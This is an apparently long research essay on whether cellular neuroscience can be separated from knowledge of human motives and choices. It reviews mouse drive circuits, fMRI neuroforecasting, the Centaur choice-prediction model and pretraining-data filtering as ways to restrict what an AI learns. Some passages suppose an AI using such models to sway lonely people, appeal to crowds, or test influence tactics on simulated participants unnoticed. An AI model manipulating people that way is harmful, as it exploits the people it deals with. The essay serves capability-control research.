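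The other group of neurons became active when the mice were reunited and sent signals directly to the first group, probably inhibiting it. Activating this second group made isolated mice seek less contact, and mice preferred the place where the group was activated. Switching it off during a reunion did not make them seek more contact, so Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the neurons or that something else can also satisfy the need. They compare this arrangement to appetite control, in which different neurons in the hypothalamus promote hunger and fullness. Activating the connections from the isolation neurons to the appetite area also made mice eat less, which shows that the two needs interact.

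Touch mattered more than sight, sound or smell. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider later sought as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. In another test, isolated mice ran through a tunnel 30 times. They sought less company afterwards if the tunnel was lined with soft cloth, but not if it was bare. Recordings showed that running through the cloth-lined tunnel inhibited more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons.

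Other neurons in the hypothalamus appear to track aggression. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, recorded from male mice that were watching other mice fight, rather than from the fighters, because the equipment requires a mouse to keep its head still. Some neurons became more active during the fight and stayed active afterwards.

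The researchers then removed the other mice and used light to activate just five of these neurons, for two seconds at a time. Activity across the wider group rose with each pulse, levelling off after the third, and faded only slowly. Stimulating neurons of a different type produced only a brief response. The persistent group therefore behaves somewhat like a dimmer switch that stays where it is set. The restrained mice showed no obvious change in behaviour, so the experiment shows that the researchers could change the internal signal, but not that activating five neurons can make a mouse attack. Computer models suggest that the signal persists because the neurons are densely connected and communicate slowly. Wang's network holds on to evidence in a similar way.

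Vinograd and colleagues also found that mice with a more stable signal had stronger connections among the neurons involved. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) describes a similar persistent signal in the same region of female mice during mating.

### Why the region matters as well as the scale

Some studies of drives need only the methods of molecular neuroscience. In *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit* (2025), researchers recorded the voltages of single neurons in slices of mouse hypothalamus. The neurons fired faster in aggressive nursing mothers than in virgin females or non-aggressive mothers. These recordings resemble those used to fit the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, but they also contain information about which animals will attack.

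*Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* (2026) reports that activating a set of neurons in the preoptic area made virgin male mice less likely to attack pups. TRPC5, the ion channel in the title, also provides the most direct link between a molecule in the hypothalamus and what people want.

*Loss of transient receptor potential channel 5 causes obesity and postpartum depression* (2024) describes people who lack the gene for this channel. Males sought food excessively and had obesity, anxiety and autism, while women had severe postpartum depression. Mice with a human mutation in the gene had similar problems. Removing the channel only from oxytocin neurons in one part of the mouse hypothalamus made both sexes obese and caused signs of depression in mothers. Increasing the amount of the channel in these neurons reversed the effects in mice with the mutation.

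This research passes the specificity test because it includes people, and it improves predictions about people with the deletion. Few people have the deletion, so knowing about it would do little to help predict a typical person's next choice. More generally, the oxytocin neurons that help control eating and maternal care in mice probably do something similar in people. The researchers needed patients to establish this because they could not have learned it from the channel's structure or from the mouse experiments alone.

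The study of TRPC5 belongs largely to the molecular tier, while a project that records from tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex as mice look at stripes belongs to the systems tier. A developer who filtered data by scale alone would accept the TRPC5 study and might reject the recordings, even though the TRPC5 study reveals more about human motives. Scale is therefore an incomplete guide to entanglement, and a developer also has to ask which part of the brain the data come from.

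Someone who had learned all of these animal circuits would have part of a model of human decisions: a procedure for weighing evidence, rough settings for it, and a list of things that mammals probably want. This could be enough to influence people in crude ways. For example, an AI that had learned only about mice might guess that a person who had been alone for days would be unusually responsive to friendly contact. But it would not know what that person considers friendly, and it could not check the guess without human data.

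### How well do mouse drives describe people?

Byrnes himself has serious doubts about how far social drives carry over between species. He suspects that human drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which are much more closely related to us than mice are. Some drives do seem to be very old. According to *Sex differences in aggression and its neural substrate in a cichlid fish* (2025), scientists have linked the region that Vinograd and colleagues studied to aggression in several species, and its counterpart in the fish was more active in males that had seen a mirror. But evidence of an old circuit for aggression does not show that the desire for a colleague's respect also comes from an old circuit.

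Even closely related animals can react differently to isolation. Liu and colleagues tested six strains of mice, and some hardly reacted while others reacted strongly. The strain that reacted most preferred the cloth tunnel after a day alone, but another showed no preference even after a longer isolation. An AI that had studied only the first of these two strains would overestimate how much touch matters to the second. It might misjudge people even more, because they can feel lonely in company.

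The evidence that human loneliness resembles isolation in rodents is mixed. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* (2025) describes brain scans in which lonelier people showed a stronger response to images of close friends or relatives in part of the striatum. In rodents, isolation makes the dopamine neurons that send signals to this area more excitable, which suggests some similarity between the species. But *The neuroexistentialism of social connectedness and loneliness* (2025) calls the human brain's representation of social disconnection "prominently cortical" and attributes this to how abstract the human experience is. Shine (2026), in *Lonesome No More*, discusses a study of nearly 50,000 people in UK Biobank that linked loneliness to a smaller volume in particular parts of the thalamus, a structure that connects many areas of the cortex. These correlations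 do not show what causes loneliness, but they give no reason to think that the mouse circuit explains most of it.

Other experiments make the boundary between Byrnes's two systems look less sharp. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* (2025) found that part of the cortex helps control how male mice respond to a short period alone. In *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026) studied mice that had spent a long time alone when young. These mice became less interested in company, and the change depended on a connection to the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes places in the learning system. Isolation had made the adults in the earlier experiment seek company instead, so an AI could easily predict the wrong direction of change.

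Byrnes could reply that the cortex and striatum take part in social behaviour because they have learned to, while the drive still begins in the hypothalamus. Experiments on animals that have already had time to learn cannot easily rule this out.

Some scientists reject the division. As Byrnes acknowledges, evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch, as would Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of thought. They think evolution gave the human mind specialised abilities, some of which would have to be in the cortex. If they are right, the structure of the human cortex contains information about people in general as well as what each person has learned, and research on the cortex is harder to separate from research on human nature than Byrnes's theory implies. Studies of newborns could help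 settle the matter, but they are difficult to interpret because some learning may begin in the womb, and by three months a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds.

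## Human cognitive neuroscience

Researchers have to study people to find out how people value money. Cognitive neuroscience is the only one of the three tiers that studies the human mind, so one might expect its models to predict human choices best.

### How researchers find a value signal

Functional MRI detects the firing of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, becomes slightly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen, which weakens the scanner's signal. The extra blood dilutes the magnetic form, so the signal rises, typically by about 1 percent, and peaks around 5 seconds after the event that caused it.

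To find a value signal, researchers first need to know what each option is worth to the volunteer, and they usually work this out from the volunteer's choices. In the earlier model of attitude to risk, someone with a = 0.7 gives a sure 50 dollars a value of 50^0.7, or about 15.5, and a sure 100 dollars a value of about 25.1. The researchers then fit an equation to the signal at each point in the brain:

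signal(t) = b₀ + b₁E(t) + b₂V(t) + noise

E(t) is the response researchers would expect, allowing for the delay in blood flow, if every offer had the same effect. V(t) is the same response with each offer's part multiplied by its value, so for this person it is about 1.6 times as large for 100 dollars as for 50. If b₂ is reliably above zero, activity at that point in the brain rises with value. Researchers often find such points in the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the striatum, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead.

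Because V(t) is estimated from choices, finding a value signal improves predictions of choices only if activity in these regions provides information that the choices do not.

### Forecasting what the public will choose

Brian Knutson, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, and his colleagues have found cases in which brain activity in a small group of people forecasts the choices of a larger one. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's own decisions, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast how the projects fared on the internet weeks later.

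Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested such forecasts on new groups of people. They used scans and choices from two laboratory experiments, on crowdfunding with 37 people and on online videos with 40. They then recruited 2,956 people online to choose among the projects and 992 to choose among the videos. The laboratory volunteers' choices explained 10 percent of the variation in the projects' popularity, activity in the two brain regions explained 25 percent, and both together explained 31 percent. For videos, the figures were 0.5, 22 and 23 percent.

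Adding the brain data raised the information about a project's popularity from 0.08 to 0.27 bits, calculated with the formula used earlier for genetic scores. These figures are rough because the reported statistics imply only about 36 projects and 32 videos.

It may seem odd that a volunteer's brain could forecast strangers' choices better than the volunteer's own choices do. To explain this, Genevsky and colleagues divide the value U of an option into two parts:

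U = V_shared + V_individual

They propose that the nucleus accumbens produces an early emotional response that people largely share, and that the medial prefrontal cortex then brings in more personal considerations. A choice reflects both, so in a small group the personal considerations add noise to the forecast. The scans partly support this account. Volunteers' responses to the same items were more alike in the nucleus accumbens (correlations of 0.44 for projects and 0.41 for videos) than in the medial prefrontal cortex (0.27 and 0.20).

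The account also predicts that brain activity should remain useful when the public differs from the volunteers. The volunteers' choices explained 19 percent of the variation in popularity among the quarter of the crowdfunding public that most resembled them demographically, but 8 percent among the quarter that resembled them least. Their brain activity explained 21 and 23 percent, respectively. Scans of 20 to 25 people were enough for a forecast.

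Researchers have applied the method widely. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists forecasts of responses to music, advertisements, loan appeals and news summaries, and notes that brain activity sometimes forecasts better than stated preferences do. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* tests the method on customers of a restaurant chain.

These forecasts pass the prediction test for groups, but each new project needs new brain scans, so an AI that had read every paper on the subject could not forecast the next project from the papers alone. It could still learn from them that people's first emotional reactions are more alike than their considered choices, which would help anyone trying to appeal to a crowd.

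### Why scans reveal little about differences between people

Forecasting which project a crowd will like is much easier than telling from a scan how one person differs from another. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used data from about 50,000 people in three large studies. They looked for links between traits, such as cognitive ability or symptoms of mental illness, and two brain measurements: the thickness of the cortex, and how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together.

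In the main analysis, the median correlation was 0.01, and only 1 percent of correlations exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in a second group of people was 0.16, which corresponds to about 0.02 bits of information.

Most earlier studies were far too small to detect such weak links. The typical brain-scanning study had about 25 participants. With so few, the 99 percent confidence interval extends 0.52 on either side of a correlation, so two teams could find strong links in opposite directions when the true link is close to zero. Journals tend to publish the strongest results, which in small studies are the most exaggerated. Even with almost 2,000 people in each of two groups, only 25 percent of the significant links in one group appeared in the other. A study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 while searching the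 whole brain.

Predictions that combined measurements from across the brain worked better. The best correlated at 0.39 with scores on tests of acquired knowledge, which amounts to about 0.12 bits of information.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the crowdfunding forecasts because they compare projects, not people. Marek and colleagues say small samples can be adequate when researchers compare the same person's brain under different conditions. The small number of projects and videos is a bigger weakness of the forecasts.

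Other researchers have since suggested ways to reduce the number of participants needed. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that studies that combine many brain measurements can work with fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) recommend better study design in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), including Marek, favour scanning each person for longer in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*. Personality remains difficult, and *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* points out that repeated scans of the same person often give different results.

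Even with better methods, an AI would need a brain scan of a stranger to use this research against them, just as it would need their DNA to calculate a genetic score.

### Predicting the brain's response to a film

An AI that could predict brain activity from a film or a speech alone would not need a scanner. Researchers at Meta have built a series of such models. One of them, *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), is a neural network that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. It won that year's Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams predicted brain responses to films.

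d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe its successor, TRIBE v2. Existing AI models first convert the pictures, sounds and words into numbers, and TRIBE v2 learns how those numbers relate to brain activity. The team trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. In the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions correlated with a group's average response at nearly 0.4. That was about twice the figure for a typical group member's own scan. In simulated experiments with pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it identified the brain regions that earlier research had linked to each.

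TRIBE v2 predicts how a brain responds to a film but not what the viewer will do next. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the brain as a "passive observer". Its predictions are also two to three times weaker in regions beneath the cortex, which include the nucleus accumbens.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether predicted brain activity could forecast behaviour. They ran the first version of TRIBE on the opening minute of 48 YouTube videos and compared the overall strength of the predicted response with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay. Because viewers often replay openings, they corrected for each moment's position in the video. After this correction, the average correlation was 0.06, which they could not distinguish from zero. Soundtrack loudness had a similar correlation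 with replays, at 0.04.

A more flexible method seemed to reach a correlation of 0.47, but a prediction based only on the average replay pattern of other videos, without brain data, reached the same correlation.

Sahu and Pandey suspect that TRIBE loses the relevant information because it learns what is typical across people. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that responses shared across people give the best forecasts. A simpler possibility is that their predictions covered only the cortex and so left out the nucleus accumbens.

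### Centaur

The broadest successful predictor of human choices was built from a language model and records of behavior, not from brain scans. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained mostly on ordinary text. They trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. A typical transcript records a person's choice between an 80 percent chance of 4 points and a guaranteed 3 points.

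The training that produced Centaur left Llama's own parameters unchanged. It adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the originals, so that the model would give the participants' responses a higher probability. This took about five days on one graphics processor.

Centaur takes the description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. The researchers tested it on the 10% of participants whose data they had held back, then on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average surprise per choice in bits, where lower numbers mean better predictions.

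| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning | 2.38 | 2.77 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The test with a new story kept the structure of the task, but participants searched for treasure by magic carpet instead of by spaceship. In the test with a third option, the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would give 1.58 bits. The reasoning questions resembled those in the Law School Admission Test, and Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning experiments.

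Centaur also passes the specificity test. In one experiment, it correctly predicted 64 percent of human players' moves and 35 percent of the moves of an artificial player with matched statistics.

For AI safety, the most important number in the table may be Llama's 0.84. Meta had not set out to model people, and Llama had no extra training on human choices, yet it came close to the 0.81 of models that psychologists had designed for the purpose. Llama did have each person's earlier choices to work from, and its training text may have included psychology papers.

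### Does Centaur work like a brain?

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with fMRI scans, which had played no part in its training. In the main comparison, 94 people had each made 300 choices in the treasure task while being scanned. The researchers gave Centaur the text of each session and used linear regression to predict the person's brain activity from the network's internal activity. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and much better than a conventional psychological model did.

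The second comparison used scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. Here Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny, only about 0.007 in the correlation.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that a match between Centaur and brain scans doesn't show that Centaur thinks as people do. The network and the brain might match simply because both respond to the same task, and the paper reports that language models without task-specific training can also match scans closely. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as on the way to a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition".

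This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but Centaur can pass the prediction test without resembling a brain.

### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

Another criticism is that a model might ignore the task and guess someone's next choice from the pattern of earlier ones, since people often repeat themselves or alternate between options. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat specialised models after they removed the task altogether. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

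In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) retested Centaur on the four tasks it had predicted best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

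However, Centaur did best on every task when it had the full text, so it was using some of the removed information. The instruction to answer "J" is also a questionable test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person pressed, and the person in the transcript did not always press J. Continuing that person's pattern was arguably the right prediction.

The most detailed test of the shortcut theory used other models trained on the same data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet removed information step by step from 27 experiments. Without instructions, their models kept 84 percent of their advantage over guessing. When vague phrases such as "some points" also replaced what participants saw and were told, the models did worse than guessing, and they did worse still when given little more than the choices.

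These models therefore relied heavily on the content of the task. The test may exaggerate this reliance, because the models had never seen such vague transcripts in training. It also doesn't settle whether Centaur does the same.

Centaur's developers came closest to replying in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Psych-201, a larger dataset of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks new to Centaur, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the language model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence against a shortcut that works only on familiar experiments, but not against one that exploits people's habits in general.

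Such a shortcut would still pass the prediction test, because people do tend to repeat their choices. It would be much less useful for influencing them, because a model that left out the offer could not predict how someone would respond to a different offer.

Centaur's developers tested whether personal details help language models predict an individual's choices. Adding facts such as age, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnosis made almost no difference. The models' information about a particular person seems to come mainly from that person's earlier choices.

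### Human models without neuroscience

Models like Centaur are becoming easier to build. Oh and Gobet matched its accuracy on new people in familiar experiments with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size. Small models did much worse on unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen the researchers trained beat the best language model that had not been trained this way.

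Binz and colleagues found that, before developers turn them into assistants, newer general language models predict human decisions better than older ones. Training the models to follow instructions or reason step by step makes them slightly worse at it.

An AI can use a model of human decisions to do psychology. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that developed theories of choice from 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers tested such theories on ten experiments with real people and found that they can generalise to humans. The whole run took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) is more sceptical about using Centaur in place of participants. But if simulated participants are good enough, an AI could test ways of influencing people without any real person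 noticing.

Centaur learned from text and behaviour, without any data from scanners, electrodes or cells. So removing all neuroscience from an AI's training data but keeping ordinary human writing would leave most of the material an AI could use to model humans. Excluding cognitive neuroscience is necessary for a restricted AI, but far from sufficient.

It is necessary largely because brain scans usually come with records of behaviour. The 94 people who searched for treasure in the scanner made 28,200 choices in total, and anyone could add those choices to a dataset like Psych-101. A developer who deleted the scans but kept the choices would probably still have the more revealing data.

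## Whether cellular knowledge can be separated from the rest in texts and data

A developer who wants an AI to know about cells but not about how people make decisions has to choose what to train it on. This is easier if neuroscientists write about cells and behaviour in separate articles, and if an AI trained on one subject learns little about the other. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from research with other aims, such as mapping the scientific literature or keeping knowledge of biological weapons out of AI models.

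### How neuroscientists divide their literature

The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* discusses a map of neuroscience that the neuroscientist Mario Senden published in 2026, made from 461,316 abstracts. Software converted each abstract into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects had similar numbers. It then linked each abstract to the 50 with the most similar numbers and searched for groups with many links among their members. It found 175 of these clusters, the largest of which has 9,155 articles on nerve pain.

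Senden had a language model judge which scales of research each cluster included. He then used the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data, to measure how strongly pairs of scales were associated. It is 1 if two scales always occur in the same clusters, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if every cluster has exactly one of them. The coefficient was 0.55 between molecular and cellular research, −0.40 between molecular research and research on whole brain regions, and −0.36 between cellular research and research on whole brain regions.

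If half of the clusters included molecular research and half included research on regions, −0.40 would mean that 30 percent of the molecular clusters also included research on regions, compared with 70 percent of the other clusters. A developer who kept only the molecular clusters would then exclude most but not all of the research on regions. The Transmitter describes the small-scale and large-scale communities as "two largely separate epistemic worlds" and attributes the divide partly to how neuroscientists train.

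The citations suggest a less divided field. Senden calculated an index, (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of citations between a cluster and other clusters and I is the number within it. A cluster whose articles cite other clusters 60 times and their own 40 times has an index of 0.2. The index was positive in 131 clusters, about 75 percent, both for the citations their articles made and for those they received.

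Citations between clusters are weaker evidence of entanglement than they seem. The average cluster contains less than 0.6 percent of the articles, so references picked at random would fall in other clusters more than 99 percent of the time. The clusters cited may also be closely related. For example, research on the molecular mechanisms of plasticity in the hippocampus informs research on how AMPA receptors move in and out of synapses. When The Transmitter grouped the 175 clusters into nine broader communities, these accounted for most of the pattern of citations.

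The hippocampal plasticity cluster makes the literature hard to divide. It is one of the field's main hubs, and it lies on the shortest citation routes between other clusters more often than the leading brain-scanning cluster does. Scientists who study plasticity often test whether a change at a synapse affects what an animal remembers, as Richard Morris did with rats in a pool. A developer would have to keep the whole cluster, including its findings on behaviour, or lose much of what is known about synapses.

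About 74 percent of the clusters include research on rodents and 71 percent include research on people, so at least 45 percent include both. Dropping every cluster that includes research on people would also remove a lot of animal research, so a developer would have to filter individual articles or sentences instead. Senden's map covers only abstracts, and an article about a receptor may discuss depressed patients in its introduction even if its abstract does not.

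Cellular knowledge may be getting harder to separate from the rest. Output grew by 4.8 percent a year in clusters that include clinical research and by 1.9 percent in clusters that include fundamental research, and several clusters on receptors shrank. If this continues, a smaller share of new articles will be about cells alone.

### Learning neuroscience without the rest of the internet

A developer who excludes most human writing might get an AI that knows too little to be useful. BrainBench, a test of whether someone can predict the results of neuroscience experiments, gives some idea of how much text is enough. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing "decreases"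 to "increases". The test-taker has to pick the real abstract.

Human experts simply chose. For language models, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each version:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A token is a word or part of a word, t is the number of tokens in the abstract, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens, so the researchers counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's answer.

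The 171 experts were right 63.4 percent of the time, and the language models averaged 81.4 percent. If confidence matches accuracy, these scores correspond to about 0.05 bits of information per question for the experts and 0.31 for the models. The models scored higher than the experts in all five subfields, including cellular and molecular neuroscience. They did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the results, so they were also using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

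These models had been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. Luo, Sun and Love tested whether that was necessary in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024). They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on only 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles. It scored 63 percent, about the same as the experts. To reach that score, it needed a vocabulary built from neuroscience text, which kept more technical terms whole. It did less well with GPT-2's ordinary vocabulary.

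With only 200 questions in the test, the 95 percent confidence interval around a score of 63 percent runs from about 56 to 70. A larger version with 774 million parameters, trained on the same articles, did better than the experts, so some of the small model's disadvantage comes from its size rather than from gaps in its training data.

*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that GPT-2 models trained only on two decades of neuroscience articles rival or exceed experts. Models trained on the same articles with the tokens in reverse order did about as well. People don't read backwards, so a high score seems to depend on statistical links between methods and results rather than on reading as people do.

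The training articles covered all of neuroscience, including behaviour and cognition, so the result shows that an AI can do without the rest of the internet, but not that it can do without psychology. Luo and colleagues planned to test whether adding psychology articles changes the score. For a restricted AI, a more useful test would be to remove the behavioural and cognitive articles and then score each subfield separately. If the model still did well on cellular questions but fell towards 50 percent on behavioural ones, the two subjects would be separable in practice. BrainBench would need to be larger for this, because it averages only 40 questions per subfield, and a score of 63 percent on 40 questions is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

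### Comparing protein models with human brains

Researchers can also look for similarities between people's brains and a model trained on molecular data. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) used brain scans of six people reading 243 sentences and gave the same sentences to language models and to three models trained on protein sequences. The protein models had learned to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, as some of the language models had with hidden words.

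For each model, Parra fitted an equation on 80 percent of the sentences to predict brain activity from the model's internal activity, then tested it on the other 20 percent. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by 0.32, an estimate of the highest correlation possible with such noisy scans. The protein models scored 0.03 or less, while the text models scored between 0.23 and 0.65. A score of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 before that division.

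The low scores are to be expected if protein sequences contain no information about how people understand language, but the test could detect knowledge of people only through responses to English. English sentences are meaningless input for a protein model because its vocabulary consists mainly of letters that stand for amino acids.

A later experiment shows how much the comparison matters. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) compared small networks trained on simple English stories or on computer code with untrained networks. All of them used the same vocabulary, which could represent English. The table gives the average correlations, not divided by a noise estimate.

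| Brain data | No training | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of people reading 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Scans of people reading 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Scans of people listening to stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrode recordings of people reading word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Untrained networks scored well above zero, and training on code added almost nothing. Training on English stories led to clearly higher scores than training on code on the two sets of sentences, but not on the other two tests. In the first row, even the untrained networks did better than the protein models, whose scores correspond to correlations of about 0.01 on the same 243 sentences. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different procedures, but it suggests that the protein models did badly partly because they could not represent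 the sentences.

A high score is also poor evidence of a human model. Parra replaced every content word in the training stories with a made-up word, and the networks matched the brain scans about as well as before. They could therefore score well without recognising words such as "money" or "afraid" in the sentences people had read. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) similarly warns against treating successful predictions of brain activity as proof that a model is organised like the human language system. To find out whether a model can predict people's choices, a developer would have to test it on choices, as Centaur's developers did.

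### Removing a subject from text

AI developers already try to keep some subjects out of training data, mainly to make models less useful for building weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which excluded about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

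The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their general abilities showed no decline. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. By comparison, a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most methods that developers apply after the main training.

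Supplying the missing information in the prompt was much more effective. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models did well. A restricted AI that can read English would have the same weakness. It might know nothing about people's attitudes to risk, but if someone gave it an article on prospect theory, it could use the article's formula to predict which gambles people will accept.

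Psychology may also be harder to filter than dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as writing offensive text. A drug's effect on gambling is a precise fact, while evidence of people's dislike of losing money, or their need for company, appears throughout novels, news reports and product reviews. Removing psychology articles from general text could leave most of this evidence in place. There would be less to remove from a collection of articles about cells.

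The same difference affects later training. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not restore their knowledge of dangerous biology. But Wikipedia has a lot of information about people, so a developer who used it to improve a restricted AI's English would also teach it some psychology. O'Brien and colleagues hope the cost of collecting specialised text will discourage people from undoing their filter, since the dataset they used is part of a collection of research datasets and tests that cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Psychology has no such obstacle, because anyone can download Psych-101.

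### Keeping biology while removing medicine

The closest parallel to removing psychology from articles about cells is an experiment that filtered medical content out of training data but kept biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and passages within them.

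With whole documents removed from their training data, the largest models needed about 30 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model to reach the same accuracy on medical text. Removing individual tokens raised this to more than 7,000 times. These models did little better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology questions.

Filtering by token works better than filtering by document partly because a document about one subject often includes short passages about another. The original GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Similarly, an AI could learn about craving from a few sentences in an article on dopamine receptors. A token filter could remove those sentences and keep the receptor measurements, whereas a document filter would have to keep or discard the whole article.

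But psychology might be harder to filter out than medicine, because people often describe feelings and choices in ordinary words. Removing a sentence such as "the drug reduced drinking in rats" would also take away evidence about what the drug does, while keeping it would reveal something about motivation. Rathi and Radford found that a poor filter can still be effective if the developer makes it stricter, though it then removes more of the useful text.

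Another method keeps the unwanted subject in a removable part of the network. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a language model and directed most of what it learned about a subject such as virology into one of them. Switching off a module had much the same effect as filtering the training data, and worked far better than filtering when only some of the relevant text was labelled. A developer could use this method to measure entanglement by training one model with a psychology module, then checking how much worse the model predicts the behaviour of cells when that module is switched off.

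### Removing a subject from measurements

An AI can also learn biology from data other than text, such as protein sequences or recordings of a cell's voltage. These data contain no remarks about patients, and a developer can often sort them by labels that already exist. The training data for Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins from its training data. This made the model's predictions about viral proteins substantially worse but had little effect on its predictions about other proteins.

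In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter systematically. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all available sequences and some without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for others.

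The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same with text, as did Roland and colleagues. This is some evidence against the fear that a more capable AI will easily work out whatever its developers leave out of the training data. However, the filtered protein models also improved as they grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.071 with the filter and by 0.196 without it. The filtered models made about a third of the progress without any viral proteins to learn from, presumably because viral proteins have much in common with others.

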